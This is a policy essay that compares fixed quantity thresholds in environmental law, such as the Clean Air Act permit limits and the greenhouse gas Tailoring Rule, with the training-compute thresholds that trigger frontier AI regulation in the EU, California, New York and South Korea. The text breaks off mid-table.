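# Fixed thresholds in environmental law and what they teach about triggers for regulating frontier AI models

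## How quantity thresholds work, and which ones now apply to AI models

A quantity threshold is a stated amount above which a legal duty applies. Environmental statutes use thresholds heavily. For example, a plant that emits, stores or releases more than a set weight of a substance must get a permit or file a report. Since 2023, several governments have also used thresholds to regulate artificial intelligence. Their rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, mostly apply to developers who use more than a stated amount of computing to train one.

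A threshold written into a statute stays fixed until someone changes it, even when conditions change. The US Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, figures Congress chose with large industrial plants in mind. These thresholds would have covered millions of small buildings if applied to greenhouse gases, so in 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency issued the Tailoring Rule, which set much higher limits. A fixed threshold in an AI law could run into the same problem.

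*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the end of Chevron deference and the major questions doctrine among the obstacles to updating a definition. Under Chevron, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, they require clear authorization from Congress for a rule of great economic weight. Leading cases on both arose under the Clean Air Act, which is how lawyers who study AI rules come to the comparison with environmental law. Whether emission limits hold any further lesson for AI has yet to be tested, since a ton of gas and an arithmetic operation are very different things to count.

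### What a threshold does, and its two errors

Some fairground rides turn away anyone shorter than 1.2 meters. The operator wants to know whether the safety bar will hold the rider, but checking that properly would mean fitting the bar to every child in line and arguing with parents. The operator therefore uses height as a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule-maker cares about. This saves the attendant from judging each case and lets families measure their child at home before they buy tickets.

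Legal thresholds are useful for the same reasons. A regulator with a small staff doesn't have to investigate every firm to find out whether the law covers it, and firms can plan ahead. *Legal Considerations* points out that without a clear line, some companies overcomply out of caution, others accidentally undercomply and are punished, and everyone spends more on litigation about what the rule covers.

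A fixed height limit produces two kinds of error. It is over-inclusive when it covers cases the rule was not meant for, as when it excludes a sturdy child of 1.18 meters whom the bar would have held. It is under-inclusive when it misses cases the rule was meant for, as when it admits a very thin child of 1.25 meters who could slide out. Moving the limit reduces one error but increases the other. Raising it to 1.3 meters would keep the thin child off, along with many children who would have been safe. Reducing both errors at once requires a better proxy or a person who checks.

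Now suppose the park installs a new bar that holds anyone over a meter tall and leaves the old sign up. The height limit on the sign was right when it was painted, but the park now needlessly turns away dozens of children a day.

Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that AI laws can do harm by covering too many models or too few. Over-inclusion puts risk plans, audits and reporting duties on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. Under-inclusion leaves dangerous models outside the rules written for them. An AI threshold can also drift into both errors at the same time. As developers spend more on training, ordinary models cross the threshold, and as better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computing, dangerous models can appear below it.

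### Training compute and FLOP

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying 0.37 by 2.9. American statutes count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot lower the count by doing the arithmetic in whole numbers.

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's guess at each next word with the real one, and nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. This costs roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, which gives a common estimate:

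training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, floating-point operations (FLOP). That is 60% of the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Any training after the first long run adds to the total.

FLOP measures the total number of operations performed, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. A cluster of 20,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations per second performs 10^19 operations per second, so it reaches 10^26 in ten million seconds, or about 116 days. The two measures are easy to confuse. Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold in operations "per second", although it applies to the cumulative total.

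More training compute has tended to produce more capable models because it allows both more weights, which let the model hold finer patterns, and more text, which contains more patterns to learn. When developers increased both together, prediction errors fell along a fairly steady curve, and skills such as translation and programming tended to improve as errors fell. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes a period of some years when a few large laboratories running a few very long computations defined the frontier. Ansari argues that the link between training compute and capability is now weakening, because developers also get capability from the computing a model uses when it answers and from the software tools they build around it. Even at its strongest, that link connects compute only to capability. *Legal Considerations* describes training compute as a proxy for capability and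 capability as a proxy for risk, so a compute threshold is two steps away from the harm that lawmakers want to prevent.

### The AI triggers as they stand in December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold into American policy in October 2023. The order imposed reporting duties on companies developing "dual-use foundation models". It described these models by their capabilities, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, and told the Department of Commerce to write a technical definition. Until the department did so, the duties covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Maldonado, no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the order was issued, and the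 first to do so was Grok 3, released in February 2025. If that is right, no released model crossed the main threshold while the order was in force.

California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025, after the order had been revoked. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency.

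The table below follows the legal texts for the EU, California and New York. These are, respectively, the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to July 27, 2026; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act as passed; and the amending bill, S. 8828, from the New York State Senate. For South Korea, the table relies on Eichen and on a law firm's summary, Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

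| Law | Number | Who is covered | Main duties | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk; the Commission can designate models below the line | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure (Article 55) | The Commission, by delegated act |
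| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework, risk assessments | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | The legislature |
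| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP or more, plus two other conditions | Developers of high-performance AI | Risk management over the model's whole life, incident reports within 24 hours, results sent to the ministry | The government, by Presidential Decree |

The threshold has a different legal effect in each system. In the EU, a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, is one that has "high impact capabilities" or that the Commission judges to be equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have those capabilities. A model below the threshold can also qualify if tests show that it is capable enough, or if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria for designation include the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark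 results and the number of users. *Legal Considerations* therefore calls the EU threshold sufficient but not necessary. "Sufficient" is slightly too strong because, as Maldonado notes, a developer above the threshold can rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

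California's threshold is more rigid. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A general model below that figure falls outside the definition, however capable it is. The threshold is a proxy for "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, serious crime committed without human oversight, or escape from control. Developers can estimate the number of operations before a training run starts, when nobody can yet measure the risk. The legislature seems to have known that the threshold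 would miss some dangerous models, because it acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

The revenue test guards against the opposite error. A company that trains a model above the line but had $400 million in revenue last year must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report, with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or send the state regular summaries of its risk assessments. The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to "large" developers. This seems a sensible way to spare small firms, but revenue is a proxy too. It excludes money from investors, so a young laboratory could raise billions, spend them on training, and stay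 in the lighter tier as long as it sold little.

New York now identifies large developers by the same $500 million revenue test as California. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced a test based on computing with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. It also dropped a $100 million floor on computing cost and coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Some differences from California remain. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. Penalties rise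 to $3 million after a first violation, and universities are exempt for academic research.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, combines a compute threshold with two other conditions. A model must reach 10^26 FLOP, represent the state of the art, and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The extra conditions should exclude models that merely used a lot of computing, but both require judgment, so a developer above the threshold has less certainty about whether the rule applies than a number alone would give. The Act leaves the figure to Presidential Decree, as Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* shows. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least a year in which the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines, except where an AI system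 causes serious social harm.

Illinois also has a statute, SB 315, which according to Maldonado matches California's definition. The United Kingdom has no statutory figure, and going by published accounts, neither does US federal law. Cooley described the states in March 2026 as acting in the absence of federal legislation. Maldonado, writing later, lists only a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, which would adopt the 10^26 definition nationally. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it gives its yearly advice on who counts as a frontier developer, to align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of the state act.

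## How the Clean Air Act's 100-ton limit came to cover millions of small buildings

The Clean Air Act's limits of 100 and 250 tons a year belong to two permit programs. Congress created the Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) program in 1977 to keep new industry from spoiling air that was still acceptable. Anyone who wants to build a large plant in such an area, or alter one in a way that increases its emissions, needs a PSD permit first. A plant counts as large if it has the potential to emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons if it is a type that Congress listed, such as a steel mill or an oil refinery. Potential to emit means the most that a plant could release in a year given its design and its enforceable limits, so an owner who plans to run the plant lightly still needs the permit.

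Getting a PSD permit takes a lot of work, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014) describes. The applicant must publish a detailed analysis of the plant's effect on the surrounding air, show that the plant won't violate any air-quality standard, and use the "best available control technology" for each regulated pollutant. The permitting office, usually a state agency, decides case by case what that technology is, considering cost and energy use. It must also hold a public hearing and reach a decision within a year.

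Congress added the Title V program in 1990. It covers running a plant, while PSD covers building or altering one, and its threshold is 100 tons a year for every type of plant. A Title V permit gathers all of a plant's duties under the Act in one document, which makes them easier to enforce, but it generally adds no new pollution controls. The owner has to submit a compliance plan, certify every year that the plant is following it, and accept inspections. The permitting office has to hold a hearing, send the draft to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and neighboring states, and answer their comments in writing.

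A refinery can meet these permit requirements. When the programs dealt with soot, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, only fairly large plants had to. State offices handled about 800 PSD applications a year, and fewer than 15,000 plants needed Title V permits.

### How a petition about cars reached boilers

In October 1999, 19 organizations asked EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in 2003, arguing that the Act gave it no power to regulate gases for their effect on the climate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), Massachusetts, 11 other states and several of the organizations challenged the refusal, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The majority held that the Act's general definition of "air pollutant" includes greenhouse gases. EPA therefore had to decide whether these gases from cars endanger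 public health or welfare, or give a reason based on the statute for not deciding.

The ruling concerned cars. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) recounts that the Court did not expect regulation to lead to "extreme measures", because EPA would have to consider cost and technology when it wrote the standards. That was true of cars, but the permit programs have no such stage, because the statute itself sets the tonnage at which a permit is required.

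EPA's reading of "any air pollutant" tied the car standards to the permits. Read literally, the phrase would require permits from large emitters of steam or oxygen. Since 1978, EPA had taken it to mean any pollutant regulated under the Act, and from 1993 it read Title V the same way. This kept harmless substances out, but it also meant that the list of pollutants could grow without a change to the permit rules. Once a greenhouse gas standard for cars took effect, those gases would be on the list, and the limits of 100 and 250 tons would apply to them.

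In a 2008 notice asking for public comment, EPA warned that the permit programs would cover small industrial sites, large office and apartment buildings, hotels and big stores. It said regulating greenhouse gases under the Act could "touch every household in the land" and still do little to reduce them.

Despite the warning, EPA issued its endangerment finding in December 2009, after a change of administration. It treated six greenhouse gases as a single pollutant that endangers health and welfare, and concluded that American cars and trucks contribute to it, producing about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and 23% of the country's. According to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency set the permit problem aside at this stage because it understood the 2007 ruling to allow only scientific considerations. The administration that gave this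 account was repealing the finding, but a federal appeals court had taken much the same view in 2012, when it rejected the argument that EPA should have weighed the "absurd" results for permits. In 2010, EPA issued the first greenhouse gas standards for cars, to take effect on January 2, 2011, and announced that the permit programs would cover the gases from that date.

None of these decisions looks careless by itself. Congress picked a sensible limit for factory smoke, EPA read a loose phrase narrowly enough to exclude steam, and the Court gave a broad definition its ordinary meaning. Together they brought church boilers under a program meant for refineries, without any change to the 100-ton limit.

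An AI law could have the same problem if its threshold depended on a definition in another law. California's SB 53 is safer, because a new federal definition would change its threshold only if the legislature voted for the change.

### Why 100 tons of carbon dioxide is so little

Sulfur dioxide comes from impurities in fuel, and nitrogen oxides form when a flame is hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air react. Both are minor by-products, so a plant has to burn a lot of fuel to release 100 tons of either. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, forms from the carbon that makes up much of the fuel itself, and each ton of carbon burned produces about 3.7 tons of it.

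A gas burner shows how large the difference is. Engineers measure heat in British thermal units (Btu), and a million Btu is very roughly what a house needs on a cold winter day. Burning enough natural gas to produce a million Btu releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide. An ordinary boiler without special controls also releases about 0.1 pound of nitrogen oxides. A year has 8,760 hours and 100 tons is 200,000 pounds, so the burner that reaches the limit by running all year has this size:

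burner size in million Btu an hour = 200,000 ÷ (pounds released per million Btu × 8,760)

A burner running all year emits 100 tons of carbon dioxide if it burns 200,000 ÷ (117 × 8,760), or about 0.2 million Btu an hour, which is the size of a large household furnace. To emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides, it must burn 200,000 ÷ (0.1 × 8,760), or about 230 million Btu an hour, a size found in factories and power stations. Some large older boilers release nearly three times as much nitrogen oxides per unit of heat and would reach 100 tons at around 85 million Btu an hour, which is still more than 400 times the figure for carbon dioxide.

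Congress's list of industrial types includes fossil-fuel boilers above 250 million Btu an hour. For nitrogen oxides from burning gas, the 100-ton limit therefore roughly matches the size of plant Congress had in mind, but it is about a thousand times too low for carbon dioxide.

The 100-ton limit fit buildings even more poorly because it counts potential emissions. A large furnace that burns for the equivalent of 1,500 hours a year at full power releases less than 20 tons of carbon dioxide, but it counts as a 100-ton source because it could run for all 8,760 hours. An ordinary house with an 80,000-Btu furnace would come to about 41 tons on the same assumption and stay below the limit. The owners at risk of being covered were those with somewhat bigger equipment, in places such as small apartment buildings, schools, churches and shops. EPA's list of groups that the rules might affect included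 hospitals, laundries and private households.

### What EPA expected to happen

EPA forecast what would happen if it applied the statute's limits to greenhouse gases as written, and the Supreme Court cited the main figures in its opinion. PSD applications would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the yearly cost of administering them would rise from $12 million to more than $1.5 billion. Decade-long delays in issuing permits would become common, and construction projects would stall across the country. The number of sources needing Title V permits would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. The yearly cost of administering those permits would rise from $62 million to $21 billion, and the newly covered owners would face permitting costs of $147 billion.

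*Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (Chappell, 2010) puts owners' Title V costs at about $49 billion a year, which suggests that the $147 billion covers roughly three years. It estimates that owners and permitting offices would together have spent about $77 billion a year, in 2007 dollars, on both programs. More than nine-tenths of that would have gone to Title V, which generally adds no pollution controls. The total excludes the cost of control equipment under PSD, which EPA had too little data to estimate.

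These forecasts are rough. EPA had no complete record of greenhouse gas emissions from individual sites, and it assumed that no owner would accept a binding limit on operation to stay out of the programs. It had no experience issuing permits for homes and commercial buildings, and guessed that they would cost 30% less than industrial permits under PSD and 50% less under Title V. But even if the true number of new Title V sources had been a tenth of the forecast, it would still have been about 40 times the existing number.

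All this paperwork would have covered a small share of the pollution. Chappell estimates that the more than six million sources emitting less than 100,000 tons a year each together released about 11% of the greenhouse gases from stationary sources, or some 630 million tons a year. That is roughly 100 tons each on average, a thousandth of what a single 100,000-ton plant releases.

Covering 11% of emissions would have cut them by less than 11%. Title V permits would have recorded emissions without reducing them. PSD permits would have required controls only for new or modified buildings, and the control for a small building would probably have been a more efficient boiler. Chappell doesn't estimate the reductions that EPA gave up by exempting small sources, because the agency had no experience controlling greenhouse gases from them.

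### The Tailoring Rule

EPA could have avoided the problem by interpreting "any air pollutant" in the permit programs to exclude greenhouse gases, as several groups asked. It refused because it thought the Act clearly required permits for large emitters of these gases. Instead, it raised the emissions threshold for greenhouse gases.

In the Tailoring Rule, EPA (2010) gave three legal grounds for using a higher limit than the statute's. Courts don't read a statute literally when the result would be absurd and contrary to what Congress wanted. They presume that Congress doesn't give agencies jobs that are impossible to administer. And they let an agency carry out a large task one step at a time, as long as it stays on course to finish. On all three grounds, EPA treated the higher limit as a temporary departure. It promised to bring the limits as close to the statute's as possible, as quickly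 as possible, "at least to a certain point".

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue anyone who builds or runs a plant without the right permit, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day. Promising not to prosecute small owners would have been simpler for EPA than writing a rule, but a neighbor could still have sued a church over its oversized boiler. EPA therefore needed a rule under which small owners were not breaking the law.

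The rule measured greenhouse gases in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a unit that weights each gas by its warming effect so that different gases can be added together. It took effect in steps.

- **Step 1, from January 2, 2011.** Nobody needed a permit because of greenhouse gases alone. A plant that needed a PSD permit anyway, because of other pollutants, had to use the best available control technology for greenhouse gases if its project added at least 75,000 tons CO2e a year. Owners who already held Title V permits had to cover the gases in them.
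- **Step 2, from July 1, 2011.** Plants with the potential to emit 100,000 tons CO2e a year needed permits even if they released little else. Changes to such plants needed a PSD permit if they added 75,000 tons.
- **Step 3, promised for July 1, 2013.** EPA committed itself to deciding by July 2012 whether to lower the numbers further, though not below 50,000 tons.
- **Later steps.** EPA would study the programs by April 30, 2015, and make another rule for small sources a year after that. Until then, no source under 50,000 tons would need a permit for greenhouse gases.

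EPA also kept the old limits, so the rule covered a plant only if it exceeded them by plain weight as well. This mattered for gases such as sulfur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in electrical equipment, which warms the planet about 24,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A site that could leak five tons of it a year would pass 100,000 tons CO2e but stay far below 100 tons by weight, so the programs would not cover it.

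EPA hoped to lower its limits in later steps by simplifying permits, for example with methods that would suit large numbers of similar boilers, which it expected to take several years to develop. In 2012, it decided not to lower the limits until at least 2016, and it never moved them closer to the statute's, although it had promised to.

The table uses Chappell's analysis to estimate roughly what each threshold would have cost compared with Step 1, under which greenhouse gases alone never trigger a permit. The amounts are yearly permitting costs in 2007 dollars, for owners and permitting offices combined.

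| Potential to emit at which greenhouse gases alone trigger a permit | Added cost a year |
|---|---|
| 100,000 tons CO2e | about $0.1 billion |
| 50,000 tons CO2e | about $0.3 billion |
| 25,000 tons CO2e | about $1.2 billion |
| The statute's 100 or 250 tons | about $77.5 billion |

Lowering the threshold from 100,000 tons to 25,000 would have multiplied the cost by about ten, and lowering it further to the statute's limits would have multiplied that higher cost by more than sixty. Small boilers are far more common than large ones, so the number of sources covered grows faster and faster as the threshold falls. On these figures, a threshold of 50,000 would have cost little, and EPA's caution in 2012 is hard to explain by national cost alone. But permitting offices, which would have had to do the extra work, had no spare staff.

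The higher limits also added little coverage. In 2014 the Solicitor General, representing the government, told the Supreme Court that plants needing permits anyway produced about 83% of greenhouse gases from American stationary sources. The additional plants that EPA wanted to reach at Steps 2 and 3 produced about 3%. That leaves about 14% for all other sources, in the same range as Chappell's 11% for sources under 100,000 tons.

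The gas burner helps explain the 3%. A burner emits 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year at a size of about 195 million Btu an hour, not far from the 230 million at which it emits 100 tons of nitrogen oxides. EPA chose 100,000 tons based on how many permits the offices could handle, but the number came close to restoring the plant size Congress had intended. Most plants of that size already needed a permit for another pollutant, so counting carbon dioxide brought in few new ones. The old limits on ordinary pollutants were already a good proxy for large greenhouse gas emissions, and Step 1 used that proxy with almost no extra permits.

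### After the Supreme Court's ruling

In June 2014, the Supreme Court held that EPA could not require a PSD or Title V permit because of greenhouse gases alone and had no power to replace the statute's thresholds with its own. EPA could still require plants that needed a PSD permit anyway to use the best available control technology for greenhouse gases, provided they emitted more than a trivial amount of those gases.

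The ruling left roughly the Step 1 rules in place, so the PSD program could still cover about 83% of the emissions when an owner built or altered a plant. In August 2015, EPA deleted the provisions that the courts had struck down, chiefly those of Step 2.

EPA still had to say what amount of greenhouse gas emissions was trivial. It had based the Tailoring Rule's figure of 75,000 tons on what permitting offices could manage. The Court didn't reject the figure, but told EPA to justify whatever level it chose by showing that smaller amounts don't matter. In October 2016, EPA proposed 75,000 tons again, this time arguing that reviewing smaller increases would achieve too little to be worthwhile. It never made the proposal final. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Recission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding Is Final*, written for companies that need permits, still used 75,000 tons in 2026.

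In February 2026, EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks, effective April 20. It mainly argues that the Act's section on vehicles covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress never clearly gave EPA the power to set climate policy. Although the 100-ton limit does not apply to cars, EPA also uses the permit episode to support the repeal. It cites its 2008 warning about an unprecedented expansion of its authority, and notes that the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2014 partly because the agency had admitted that the permit programs were unworkable for most sources of greenhouse gases.

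Kranz and colleagues, at Harvard Law School, reply that the Supreme Court rejected very similar arguments in 2007 and treated whether EPA may regulate a gas as a separate question from how it should do so. Their argument seems stronger under current precedent. But the 2007 decision passed by a single vote, and they expect the dispute to go from the federal appeals court in Washington to the Supreme Court, which may now rule differently.

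The repeal's effect on permits is unsettled. Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* notes that the repeal does not itself remove any greenhouse gas limits that apply to stationary sources under PSD. But the duty to use the best available control technology covers only pollutants that are "subject to regulation" under the Act, and the car standards first gave greenhouse gases that status. Trinity Consultants warns that if the repeal survives in court, PSD may no longer apply to these gases unless another standard, such as the one for power plants, keeps them regulated. In *Rescission of the Clean Air Act Endangerment Finding*, Spencer Fane expects EPA to repeal the rest of the Tailoring Rule as well.

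The power plant standards may not last long either. On September 14, 2026, EPA (2026) repealed most of the greenhouse gas limits it had set for power plants in 2024 and proposed to repeal the rest. That would leave standards such as those for methane from oil and gas sites, and Kranz and colleagues noted in March that EPA had not explained what it planned to do about them. Until EPA explains or the courts rule, a company planning a new gas-fired plant can't be sure whether its PSD permit must address carbon dioxide.

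## Other environmental limits that caught too many or too few

The greenhouse gas episode could be an outlier, since few limits will ever be a thousand times too low. Two other American limits and a European one give some idea of whether milder versions of the problem occur elsewhere.

### Farm manure under a rule for chemical leaks

Two American statutes require companies to report large releases of dangerous chemicals immediately. Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA, the Superfund law), companies report to the federal government. Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (EPCRA), they report to state and local authorities, and the public has a right to see the reports. Both laws require a report when a release reaches the chemical's "reportable quantity", which EPA sets. That quantity is 100 pounds a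 day for ammonia and for hydrogen sulfide.

That figure makes sense for a leaking tank at a cold store, where the gas comes out suddenly in one place and someone can shut a valve. But rotting manure gives off both gases too. A steer in a feedlot releases very roughly a quarter of a pound of ammonia a day, so about 400 steers reach the limit on an ordinary day. When the question reached the federal appeals court in Washington, none of the parties argued that commercial farms stayed under 100 pounds, as Williams and Brown noted in *Waterkeeper Alliance v. EPA* (2017).

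CERCLA requires only a yearly notice for releases that go on steadily. But a farmer still has to know the amount released, and experts had not settled on a way to measure gas that drifts off barns, yards and manure ponds.

In December 2007, EPA proposed to exempt farms from reporting gas from manure. It had never acted on such a report and could not foresee a case in which it would, because an emergency crew cannot respond to gas spread over a whole farm. It asked the public for counterexamples, and a year later it made the exemption final. The rule exempted all farms under CERCLA, but under EPCRA the largest still had to report, such as those that confined more than 1,000 cattle or 55,000 turkeys, because people had told EPA that they wanted to know about emissions from these farms. In effect, EPA had replaced a threshold based on the weight of gas with one based on the number of animals.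 This looks like an improvement, since a farmer can count cattle much more easily than measure ammonia.

Both sides sued. Environmental groups argued that the two laws cover every release above the limit, and that it made no sense to exempt manure on a farm but not the same manure at a zoo or a slaughterhouse. The National Pork Producers Council argued that the laws exist for emergencies, so public curiosity did not justify keeping the duty for large farms.

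In April 2017, the court sided with the environmental groups and struck down the whole exemption. CERCLA requires a report of "any release" at or above the reportable quantity. Congress had listed its own exceptions, among them engine exhaust and the normal use of fertilizer. According to Williams and Brown, that list alone might have left EPA free to add more. But Congress had combined the list with a sweeping duty and had left out phrases such as "as appropriate", which would have given the agency some choice. Courts let agencies waive a requirement that achieves nothing, but the comments EPA had received persuaded the judges that the reports had some use.

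EPA could have raised the reportable quantity for ammonia enough to excuse most farms, but that would also have excused dangerous leaks from tanks. The 100-pound limit was reasonable for the releases it was written for, but it caused problems when applied to slow, spread-out releases of the same gas.

Farm groups expected that 100,000 to 200,000 farms would have to report. EPA asked the court to delay the ruling's effect while the agency wrote guidance on estimating emissions, and the court agreed to wait until mid-November. When EPA asked for more time, Waterkeeper Alliance (2017) opposed the request and urged the court to supervise the agency for three years, but EPA got the extra time. In March 2018, before the ruling had taken effect, Congress passed the Fair Agricultural Reporting Method (FARM) Act as part of a spending law. The act exempts air emissions from animal waste at farms from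 CERCLA reporting.

The FARM Act didn't mention EPCRA, which also requires reports of some releases that CERCLA leaves out, but only if the release "occurs in a manner" that would require a CERCLA report. In 2019, EPA decided that farm emissions no longer met this condition, because Congress had exempted them from CERCLA reporting. EPA had interpreted the phrase the same way since 1987 for other exempt releases, such as the spraying of registered pesticides.

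Environmental groups challenged the 2019 rule too. The Biden administration took it back for review, asked in November 2023 for comments on restoring the reports, and then told the court that it was not in a position to go ahead. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the rule in *Rural Empowerment Association for Community Help v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). The judge interpreted the statute independently, without the deference that agencies received under Chevron. The groups appealed, and the appeals court had not yet set a date for argument in late June 2026, when the State of Utah (2026) and 24 other states filed a brief supporting the farmers.

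### Small firms' hazardous waste

The next limit, by contrast, caught too few firms. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA) governs hazardous waste from production to final disposal. In 1978, EPA proposed to exempt firms that produced less than 100 kilograms a month, about half an oil drum. When it issued the rules in May 1980, it raised the exemption to 1,000 kilograms, about five drums, because regulators could not cope with so many firms at once. It said it planned to lower the limit to 100 kilograms within a few years.

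EPA estimated that the higher exemption would excuse about nine in ten firms but only about 1% of the waste, which makes the limit look close to ideal. By comparison, the sources that the Tailoring Rule left out accounted for about 14% of greenhouse gases from stationary sources, according to government figures from 2014.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for Congress, disagreed. It concluded that EPA's contractors had greatly underestimated how much waste small firms produced, called the 1,000-kilogram limit technically unjustified, and recommended 100 kilograms or less. It also wanted less of this waste sent to ordinary landfills, which may have been the more important point. Large plants produced enormous weights of dilute wastewater and treated much of it on site, while a garage or dry cleaner below the limit could lawfully send its used solvent to the town dump.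 Share of total weight is a poor measure of danger when small firms' waste is more concentrated and ends up somewhere worse.

At congressional hearings, even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members included many of the firms concerned, supported a lower limit. In November 1984, Congress lowered the limit to 100 kilograms and told EPA to write rules for firms between the old and new limits. If EPA missed the deadline of March 31, 1986, requirements written into the statute would take effect automatically. EPA issued its rules that month.

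The number of regulated firms rose steeply. *Regulations Governing Hazardous Waste Generators*, an EPA manual, counts about 15,000 firms above 1,000 kilograms in 2005. In a letter, EPA estimated that more than 215,000 firms were above 100 kilograms and another 455,000 to 700,000 were below. The counts come from different years, but together they suggest that the old 1,000-kilogram limit would cover around 2% of firms and that the current 100-kilogram limit covers between a quarter and a third.

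Such an increase would have been hard to defend if every firm had faced the full rules. In the 1986 rule, EPA said it had to balance protecting health against an instruction to minimize the burden on small businesses, and it gave firms between the new limit and the old one lighter duties. The full duties still began at the old limit of 1,000 kilograms. EPA's *Hazardous Waste Generator Regulatory Summary* still listed both limits in 2017, more than 30 years after Congress acted.

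That summary also lists a much lower limit for acutely hazardous waste, such as cyanides and some pesticides. A firm that produces more than one kilogram of it a month has the same duties as one that produces 1,000 kilograms of ordinary hazardous waste. President Biden's 2023 order on AI happened to use the same 1,000-to-1 ratio between its limits for general and biological models. In both cases, the lower limit applies to a kind of waste or model that can do more harm in small amounts or at a small size.

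### Pigs, hens and cattle in the European Union

Since 1996, EU law has required large pig and poultry farms to hold the same kind of environmental permit as factories. The limits were 2,000 fattening pigs, 750 sows or 40,000 birds. In April 2022, the European Commission proposed to replace them with a single limit of 150 livestock units and to include cattle for the first time. A dairy cow counts as 1 unit, a sow as 0.5, a fattening pig as 0.3, a laying hen as 0.014 and a broiler (a chicken raised for meat) as 0.007.

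The Commission had some basis for choosing 150. It estimated that this figure would cover 13% of commercial farms, which together produced 60% of the ammonia and 43% of the methane from EU livestock. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted 350 units for cattle and pigs and 280 for poultry. The European Parliament wanted to keep the old limits and leave cattle out. Parliament's position passed by 396 votes to 102, with 131 abstentions, according to its *Industrial emissions*. The European Parliament's *Pollution* gives the thresholds in the deal that followed: 350 units for pigs, 300 for laying hens, 280 for broilers and 380 for farms with both pigs and poultry. Cattle had no threshold, but the deal included a promise that the Commission would review the matter by December 31, 2026.

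Converting the units back into animals makes it easier to see what the negotiators did.

| Animals | Limit since 1996 | Commission's proposal, 2022 | Agreed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fattening pigs | 2,000 | 500 | about 1,170 |
| Sows | 750 | 300 | 700 |
| Laying hens | 40,000 | about 10,700 | about 21,400 |
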